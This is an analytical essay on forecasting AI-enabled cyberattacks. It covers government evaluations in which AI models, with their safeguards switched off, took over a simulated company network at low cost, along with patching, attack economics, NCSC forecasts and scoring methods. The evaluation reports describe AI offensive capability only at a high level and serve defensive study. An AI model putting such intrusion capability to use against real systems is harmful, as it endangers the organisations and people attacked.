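| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 (AISI, median) |

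The drop from $8,000 to $168 overstates the change, because Hutchins used list prices and AISI estimated the cost of the actual runs. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens. Falcon Internet gives GPT-6 Astra's list price as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. If GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same, Hutchins's method gives $731 to $3,655 per success, at least four times AISI's figure. A discount for text the model has already read probably explains much of the gap. Reducing Hutchins's lower estimate for Mythos by the same factor gives about $1,900. On this rough comparison, the price of a takeover fell about elevenfold in eight months, even though the second network was harder.

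At $50 an hour, a person would have charged $1,000 for the 20 hours of work in the April test. AI probably cost more than that in April, but it clearly cost less by December.

Zero Energy still differs from a real company in important ways. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and disabled a Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. A badly configured router also unintentionally let the models reach protected services from the start. But the network lacked the forgotten servers and careless users that often make real break-ins easier. AISI describes its result as a lower bound, according to KBY Technologies.

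The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) appeared on the same day. As KBY Technologies reported, the agency warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. But the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards. Defenders could probably detect such attacks, but detection would help only if someone responded in time.

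If each attempt cost $168 and the missing defenders stopped 49 of every 50, a success would cost $8,400, which is back in Hutchins's range. A ransomware group could still recover that from one company that pays, but it would be far too much to spend on breaking into a household's computer.

Tests on real software also show where skilled people still outperform AI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, including some in widely used software. But it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the most difficult category. These failures may not matter for many attacks. Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four AI companies got into real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic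 means such as reusing exposed passwords.

### Finding, fixing and installing

A patch protects a system only after the system's owner installs it. AI has greatly sped up the earlier steps of finding the flaw and writing the fix. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in a November 2026 speech for the agency's annual report that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Alexander Martin reported that large software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update.

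Many organizations haven't sped up their patching to match. In the British survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, though some of the others may update automatically and not need one. The NCSC now asks organizations to patch internet-connected systems within hours.

A company can know about a patch and still fail to install it everywhere, as the credit agency Equifax did in 2017. Murphy and Stone recount that in March of that year, the makers of a web program announced a serious flaw, and the US government alerted Equifax. The company patched its systems within days but missed one old application because it had no reliable list of the software it was running. Attackers got in two months later and took records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, an audit had recommended automated patching and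 a proper software inventory.

A rough measure of the danger is

days exposed = days until the owner installs the patch − days until attackers have a working exploit

Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 study in which skilled researchers took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into an exploit. If attackers that slow learned of a flaw when its patch came out, a company that patched in two weeks would have been safe, and one that took 60 days would have been exposed for 39 days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, the first company is exposed for 13 days and the second for 59. The slow company would still be worse off, but patching in two weeks would no longer keep the reasonably careful one safe.

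One update can contain hundreds of fixes, so a company that updates automatically may hardly notice a surge in their number. The surge is harder on organizations that test each update before installing it, and on those with old systems whose makers no longer issue patches.

### Who gains as both sides invest

NCSC officials have emphasized different sides of this race. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that AI-enabled attacks would probably increase because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. He began with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical. Defenders often face problems that aren't technical. A hospital has to make sure its AI model doesn't switch off something patients need, while an attacker can let a model experiment on someone else's network.

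The annual report six weeks later said the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own the systems, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behavior. They can also run the same models before attackers do. The British government tried this in a pilot on its own live systems and found hundreds of potential security problems. But the report added that the advantage depends on investment and isn't guaranteed.

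Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described in 2019 how both views could be right at different times. As Murphy and Stone summarize their argument, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at low levels of investment and the defender at high levels. An attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, but a system has a limited number of flaws, and a thorough enough defender can find them all.

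A simplified version makes the pattern visible. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes each one with probability b. The number that the attacker knows about and the defender has missed is, on average,

N × a × (1 − b)

With 100 flaws, this gives:

| Attacker finds | Defender finds and fixes | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
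| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99% | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 81 |

When both sides improve together, the attacker's position gets better until each finds half the flaws, and then it gets worse. Even when each finds 99 percent of them, the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of knowing at least one flaw that the defender has missed. Defenders therefore need to be nearly perfect or have other ways to stop an intruder. The last row shows a company whose attackers have AI while its own security stays the same. Murphy and Stone think many companies are in this position because they have spent little on security and got away with it, since attackers had too few people to target them.

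The formula assumes a system that doesn't change, but companies keep adding software, and AI helps them write more of it. It also counts a flaw as fixed only when the patch is installed. Even so, a thousand kernel fixes in one month imply that earlier searches had found only a small share of the flaws, so Linux may still be in the phase where more searching by both sides helps attackers. If the monthly number of fixes falls while people search just as hard, that phase is probably ending.

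In the short term, Chismon's view looks stronger because finding flaws has sped up much more than installing patches. Over a longer period, the optimistic view is plausible for companies like Apple and Google and for people whose devices update themselves, but it is much less convincing for organizations that still take months to patch.

### Getting the money out

AI does little to help a thief who has plenty of stolen passwords but no safe way to use them. Suppose a gang has 1,000 money mules, each able to handle two transfers of $2,000. It can move $4 million, whether AI phishing has brought it 10,000 bank logins or a million. AI might help recruit mules, since recruiting, like phishing, relies on persuasive messages, but nobody seems to have measured whether it has. Banks can still delay or reverse suspicious transfers, and refund rules give them a reason to do so.

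The 2017 WannaCry outbreak shows that an attack can infect many computers and still earn little. Murphy and Stone put the losses at more than $4 billion, but victims sent the attackers only about $250,000. That is about $1 for every $16,000 of losses, or a little over $1 per infected computer. The attackers' motive is still unclear, so they may not have cared much about the money. A criminal who wanted money would have needed fewer victims and a better way of dealing with each one.

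Zhuo and colleagues point out that criminals have relied on generic methods such as ransomware because it cost too much to study each victim. An AI model could do that work by reading through a company's stolen files, finding the most damaging ones and working out what the company can afford to pay. Criminals would still need a way to collect the money, but cryptocurrency had already made cashing out easier for ransomware and investment fraud before they had useful AI.

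Criminals also have to avoid arrest. Investigators often identify them from habits such as reusing tools and working at certain hours. Murphy and Stone expect AI to hide many of these habits, because it can write new tools and work around the clock. That should embolden some attackers. But investigators could still trace stolen money, so thieves have more reason to stay cautious than attackers who don't take any.

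Spies and saboteurs never had to make money from their attacks. The people who took the Equifax records were Chinese state hackers, according to Murphy and Stone, so they didn't need to find a buyer for 148 million files. They were limited by how many skilled staff they had to break in and how many analysts they had to read what they stole, and AI can help with both. The NCSC predicts in its annual report that China and Russia will routinely use AI in their cyber operations by 2028, Alexander Martin reported.

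Saboteurs also needed expert knowledge of each plant. In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts, The Decoder reported. The simulation doesn't show that a model would cause physical damage at a real plant, where engineers can take over by hand. But this kind of expertise is probably less scarce than it was when Stuxnet took years to prepare. Fear of retaliation still restrains governments, though it may weaken if AI makes attackers harder to identify.

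The table gives the state of each restraint in December 2026.

| Restraint | State | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing to each victim | Gone | Czybik and colleagues paid about $0.03 per personalized email |
| Filters that judge an email's wording | Gone for well-written personal email | A commercial filter flagged 1 of 3,949 |
| Filters that judge senders and links | Intact | Reused sender names would have exposed the same campaign |
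| Shortage of skilled intruders | Weakened | AISI's median cost was $168 per takeover, but the network had no human defenders, and most of Irregular's harder challenges remain unsolved |
| Patching, where updates install quickly | Intact | AI is speeding up fixes, and most attacks in autumn 2026 used known weaknesses |
| Patching, where updates wait for weeks | Weakened | Only 32% of British businesses had a two-week policy, and exploits may now take far less than three weeks |
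| Cash-out through banks | Intact | Each mule is good for only one or two transfers, and banks can reverse many of them |
| Cash-out through cryptocurrency | Weakened before AI | Ransomware and investment fraud grew without it |
| Cash-out for spies and saboteurs | Never a restraint | State hackers took the Equifax records without needing to sell them |
| Expert knowledge of industrial systems | Weakened, in simulation only | Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts |

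## How can a forecaster use this record?

A forecaster who knows which restraints still hold also needs a starting probability, which usually comes from a set of similar past cases (a reference class). AI-enabled offense belongs to two classes in which forecasters made opposite errors. People who warned about cyberattacks mostly expected too much harm, while people who forecast AI progress mostly expected too little.

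### Two reference classes

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

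METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of mostly software tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Two more years at that pace would bring the horizon to about 2,700 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

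The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. At the current pace, an error that large moves the date when models reach a given task length by only about four months. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. In January, METR (2026) reported that switching to a new task set cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises yearly growth from about 10-fold to 17-fold. Doublings also aren't all equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes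 to 5 hours.

Some forecasts of AI progress were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, contained many measurable predictions, which two of its writers graded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026). They found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75 percent. Other forecasts looked worse at first than they do now. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. In March, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). METR's November figure is well within that range, although the models would probably have scored higher on the older, easier tasks.

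The forecasts that were too low also share a cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Forecasters who expected a slowdown underestimated many things at once, so a dozen of their misses are much weaker evidence than twelve independent errors would be.

Even so, a forecaster can rely more on the record of AI forecasts to judge capability (whether an attack is possible and whether attackers can get the means), and more on the record of cyber alarms to judge whether attackers will adopt it and how much harm they will do. Todd's review gives this split some support. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right, even though they were wrong about the mathematics.

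The split has an exception. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Paying customers adopted AI faster than forecasters expected, and criminals could too once doing so is profitable.

### What the NCSC forecast for 2028

In its annual report of November 3, 2026, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that Britain's critical infrastructure would face a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware by 2028, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Britain should expect AI cyberattack in next two years, NCSC says*. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* describes the agency's assessment team as part of the Professional Heads of Intelligence Assessment, and British intelligence analysts share a probability scale on which "highly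 likely" means 80 to 90 percent.

The probability term changed as the forecast spread. Burrows (2026), in *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, called such attacks "likely", which means 55 to 75 percent on the same scale. That more than doubles the implied chance that the forecast fails, from 10–20 percent to 25–45 percent. The headline of the agency's own press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, gave no probability and described the UK as "facing" the attacks within two years.

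EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) also gave a different deadline, "before 2028", which leaves 14 months instead of 24. If the chance of an attack is the same every month, an 85 percent chance over 24 months falls to about 67 percent over 14.

The NCSC has made several related forecasts since 2025.

| What the NCSC forecast | Term | Meaning on the scale |
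|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers use AI automation to evade defenses and work at larger scale by 2027 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defenses lag or don't change | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Attackers use AI against known flaws in old infrastructure technology by 2028 | "Likely" in June 2026, "highly likely" in July | 55–75%, then 80–90% |
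| A ransomware attack on infrastructure with AI-powered malware by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |

The three forecasts for 2027 come from the NCSC assessment of May 2025. The June wording of the forecast about old technology comes from RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, which is an account of a speech, and the July wording comes from a parliamentary answer that EconoTimes reported. The agency may have grown more confident in the weeks between them, or the account of the speech may be a loose paraphrase.

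### A question that people can score

Two people could disagree in 2028 about whether the November forecast came true, because "AI-powered malware" might mean a program that consults an AI model while it runs, or any program that an AI model helped to write. Some attacks may already fit the broader meaning without anyone knowing, since criminals who can program use AI assistants for ordinary coding.

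"Critical infrastructure" is also broader than it sounds. The British government's list includes food, so an attack on a supermarket's refrigerators might count. Hackers attacked refrigeration systems at several French supermarkets in October 2026, and the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, cited this as a warning. Car making is not on the list, so an attack like the one on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 would not count. The 2025 attack cost the company about £196 million directly, according to *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (Constantin, 2026).

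Scoring a forecast about AI-enabled attacks also requires someone to announce that AI was involved. *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that a planned law would require regulated organizations to tell the NCSC about significant incidents within 24 hours. But the NCSC might keep those reports private, so a scorer needs a public source.

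A clearer version of the question could be, "Will ransomware that an AI model wrote or directed disrupt a service of a UK critical infrastructure operator between November 3, 2026, and November 3, 2028, according to a public statement by the operator, a regulator or the NCSC?"

The ransomware part of this is close to certain. In Scotland alone, O'Sullivan lists an attack that crippled the Western Isles council in 2023, a gang's theft of patient data from the health board in Dumfries and Galloway in 2024, and an attack on West Lothian's school network in 2025. Not all of these would meet the definition, but the uncertainty is mostly about whether attackers use AI in this way, and whether anyone can tell and reports it.

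### Multiplying the five steps

The table applies the five claims that make up an alarm to this case. The probabilities are illustrative, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step, by November 2028 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Possible: AI-powered ransomware works | 99% | 99% |
| Means: capable attackers can get it | 97% | 96% |
| Adoption: someone uses it against UK infrastructure | 90% | 86% |
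| Success: at least one attack disrupts a service | 85% | 73% |
| Harm: at least one attack is severe | 30% | 22% |

The probability of an attack is 86 percent if failed attempts count, which matches the NCSC's "highly likely". If the attack has to succeed, the probability is 73 percent, which is only "likely". The probability of severe harm is 22 percent. If there is a 60 percent chance that someone publicly confirms AI's role in a successful attack, the probability of a yes on the question as worded above is about 44 percent. A forecaster could therefore agree with the NCSC and still bet on no.

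The 30 percent for harm comes from a rough calculation. EconoTimes reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the 12 months to May 2026, and believed that about 75 percent had links to states. That leaves around 50 a year, or 100 over two years, that criminals may have caused. Suppose that 4 of those 100 turn out to be successful attacks with AI-powered ransomware. CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* reports that 18 of the 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025 were "highly significant", the level that includes a serious impact on the government or essential services. If each of the four attacks has the same 9 percent chance of being that bad, the chance that at least one is severe is

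1 − (1 − 18/204)⁴ = 31%

The 9 percent is hard to justify because most ransomware attacks never become nationally significant, though infrastructure attacks probably do so more often than other attacks.

If AI removes the shortage of skilled intruders, and attackers carry out 20 successful attacks in those two years instead of 4, the chance that at least one is severe rises to 84 percent. Adoption and success also become nearly certain, at say 98 percent each, and the final probability rises from 22 to 77 percent. A forecaster who changed only the adoption step to 98 percent would have gotten 24 percent. Most of the change comes from the number of attacks, which a single probability for "someone adopts it" does not show.

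The steps also depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as how good the tools will be, so it is safer to work through each scenario separately and average only at the end. Suppose the tools are equally likely to turn out excellent or mediocre. If they are excellent, adoption, success and severe harm each have a 90 percent chance, and if they are mediocre, each has a 30 percent chance. The chance of all three is 73 percent (0.9³) in the first scenario and 3 percent (0.3³) in the second, which averages to 38 percent. Averaging each step first gives 60 percent per step, and multiplying those averages gives 22 percent, which is too low.

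### Updating a base rate

A base rate is how often the predicted kind of event occurred in the reference class. The reference class here is twelve warnings: the Michelangelo virus, a phone virus epidemic, Wang's threshold for phone viruses, the death of email, "Cyberwar Is Coming!", fast worms, cyberterrorism, Conficker, a cyber Pearl Harbor, criminal chatbots, phone billing fraud and ransomware. The harm became roughly as serious as the warning implied in only the last two cases, so the base rate is 2 in 12, or about 17 percent.

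Bayes' rule shows how far a new piece of evidence should move that figure:

P(alarm right, given the evidence) = P(E if right) × P(right) / [P(E if right) × P(right) + P(E if wrong) × P(wrong)]

The evidence, E, could be the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported on November 24, 2026. Suppose such a report had an 80 percent chance of appearing by now if severe harm is coming by 2028, and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. Then

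0.8 × 0.167 / (0.8 × 0.167 + 0.4 × 0.833) = 29%

The report raises the probability only from 17 percent to 29 percent, because AI-assisted attacks could well have increased even if no severe harm were to follow.

The FBI and Japan's privacy regulator also reported increases in the autumn. These two reports should count for much less than the first, because all three may reflect the same few tools and the same wave of attacks. A forecaster who treated the two as independent evidence, each as strong as the first, would arrive at 62 percent.

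The base rate is very uncertain because it comes from only twelve cases. Allowing only for chance, two successes in twelve are compatible with any true rate between about 2 percent and 48 percent. Starting from 2 percent, the same evidence leads to about 4 percent, and starting from 48 percent, it leads to about 65 percent. The true uncertainty is larger still, because two of the cases concern the same phone viruses and people chose most of the others for their fame. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that severe harm is less likely than not, but there are too few cases to tell a probability of 17 percent from one of 10 or 30.

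The five steps give an estimate of 22 percent, and Bayes' rule gives 29 percent. These are fairly close, but that is only mildly reassuring because both depend on invented inputs.

### Scoring two forecasters

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from the outcome:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the score is averaged over all the questions. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

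Ann and Carl both put the chance of a successful AI-powered ransomware attack on British infrastructure at 85 percent. Ann assumes that such an attack would be a disaster, so she also puts the chance of severe harm at 85 percent. Carl puts the chance of severe harm at 22 percent.

| What happens by the deadline | Ann's score | Carl's score |
|---|---|---|
| An attack without severe harm | 0.373 | 0.035 |
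| An attack with severe harm | 0.023 | 0.315 |
| No attack | 0.723 | 0.385 |

Ann wins only if severe harm occurs. Even then, she may not be the better forecaster, since Carl gave it about a one-in-five chance. It would take dozens of questions to tell who forecasts better, which is a good reason to ask about small, frequent events as well as large ones.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. Fithian used a set of such rules to test ways of estimating time horizons. Proper scoring rules work poorly for very rare events, though. In a year without a catastrophe, a forecaster who gave it no chance scores only 0.0001 better than one who gave it 1 percent, and it could take centuries to learn which of them was right.

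### What would move a forecast

Incident counts would be the obvious thing for a forecaster to watch if their definitions stayed the same, but the NCSC's may have changed. The agency classed 204 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2025 and 80 in the following year, a fall of 61 percent while AI models were getting much better at hacking. Yet in April 2026 Horne said the number was "fairly steady", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*. At the earlier rate of 17 a month, the agency would have passed 80 by late January. Either Horne meant a different count or the agency changed how it classifies incidents, so the fall is weak evidence that attacks became less serious. It also gives no information about the rise that the NCSC dates from September.

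The count of infrastructure incidents has a similar problem. Computer Weekly reported that the NCSC had managed 200 such incidents between January and May 2026, while EconoTimes gave a nearly identical number for 12 months. The first report implies 40 a month and the second about 17. A forecaster who compared one year's figure from one outlet with the next year's from the other could find a large rise or fall that never happened.

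Insurance claims are more promising because insurers check claims before paying them and know how many policies they have sold, so a forecaster can calculate a claim rate. The NCSC (2024) reported that businesses with Cyber Essentials, its certificate for basic security, were 92 percent less likely to make a claim. Careful companies may be more likely to get the certificate, so this doesn't show that the certificate prevents 92 percent of attacks. The trend in claims among similar policies would be more useful to a forecaster than this single comparison. But insurers change their terms, and many victims have no insurance.

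The time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks could provide an earlier signal. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* put it at days and warned that AI could cut it to hours. A forecaster should raise the forecast after such a fall only if owners don't also patch faster.

| Measurement | Step it bears on | What would raise the forecast |
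|---|---|---|
| Time from patch to first attack, and the share of owners who have patched by then | Success | Attackers speed up and owners don't |
| Claims per 1,000 insurance policies on unchanged terms | Success and harm | A rise across several insurers |
| Severe incidents under a fixed definition | Harm | A rise lasting more than one or two quarters |
| Share of incidents at large organizations that began in one of four common ways, which was 88% in the year to August 2026 | Means | A clear fall, which could mean that AI is opening new routes |
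| Attempts by AI tools against defended networks, and how many succeed | Success | More successes per 100 attempts |

The four common ways listed in that table are exploiting programs exposed to the internet, phishing, misusing valid accounts and exploiting remote access. If the share stays at 88 percent while the total grows, that would support the NCSC's view that AI mainly speeds up familiar attacks.

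### Preparing for the worst without crying wolf

A low probability doesn't settle what a government should do. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) warned of a "cascading cyber crisis" in which attacks spread from one sector to another and disrupt essential services, supply chains and the economy. Preparing for that pays off if

p × r × L > C

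where p is the chance of the crisis, r is the share of the damage that preparation would prevent, L is the damage and C is the cost. O'Sullivan reports that the British government has announced £60 million for the first phase of an AI defense system and £70 million for a center that looks for weaknesses in infrastructure. If a crisis would cost £100 billion and these projects would prevent a tenth of the damage, they are worthwhile as long as the chance of a crisis is above 1.3 percent.

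The argument is valid, but it can justify almost anything because its supporters can always imagine a larger L. It is much safer to choose measures that also help against ordinary attacks. Constantin cites government research estimating that malicious cyber activity costs UK organizations £14.7 billion a year. If the £130 million reduced that cost by 0.9 percent for one year, it would pay for itself even without a catastrophe.

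Near misses also help to estimate p. The UK and the European Union blamed Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's power grid in December 2025. The attack failed, but the NCSC said it could have cut power to 500,000 people. A scorer would record a quiet month, yet the attempt is useful evidence because it shows that someone was willing to try. The willingness of states is one of the least certain parts of any catastrophe forecast.

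The objection to preparing is that false alarms cost money and erode trust. Acting on a warning can also be disruptive. After researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites, Edinburgh's council took its website offline in October 2026. Suppose a shutdown like that costs £50,000 and an intrusion would cost £1 million. The shutdown is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an intrusion is above 5 percent. At exactly 5 percent, 19 of every 20 shutdowns would be unnecessary, and the policy would still be reasonable. So a long list of false alarms doesn't prove that raising them was wrong.

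People who have to respond to warnings may stop trusting them after repeated false alarms. If one in ten organizations stops listening after each false alarm, a rate invented for illustration, about 14 percent will still be listening when the twentieth warning arrives. The real rate may be much lower. Agencies can limit the loss of trust by stating the probability, so that a 5 percent warning followed by nothing doesn't look like a mistake. A headline that turns "highly likely" into a plain prediction makes it look like a mistake when nothing happens.

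Specific warnings should also prove more reliable than general ones, because the recipient can check them. Auditors found that the Western Isles council had identified in 2021–22 many of the weaknesses behind the 2023 attack on its systems and never fixed them.
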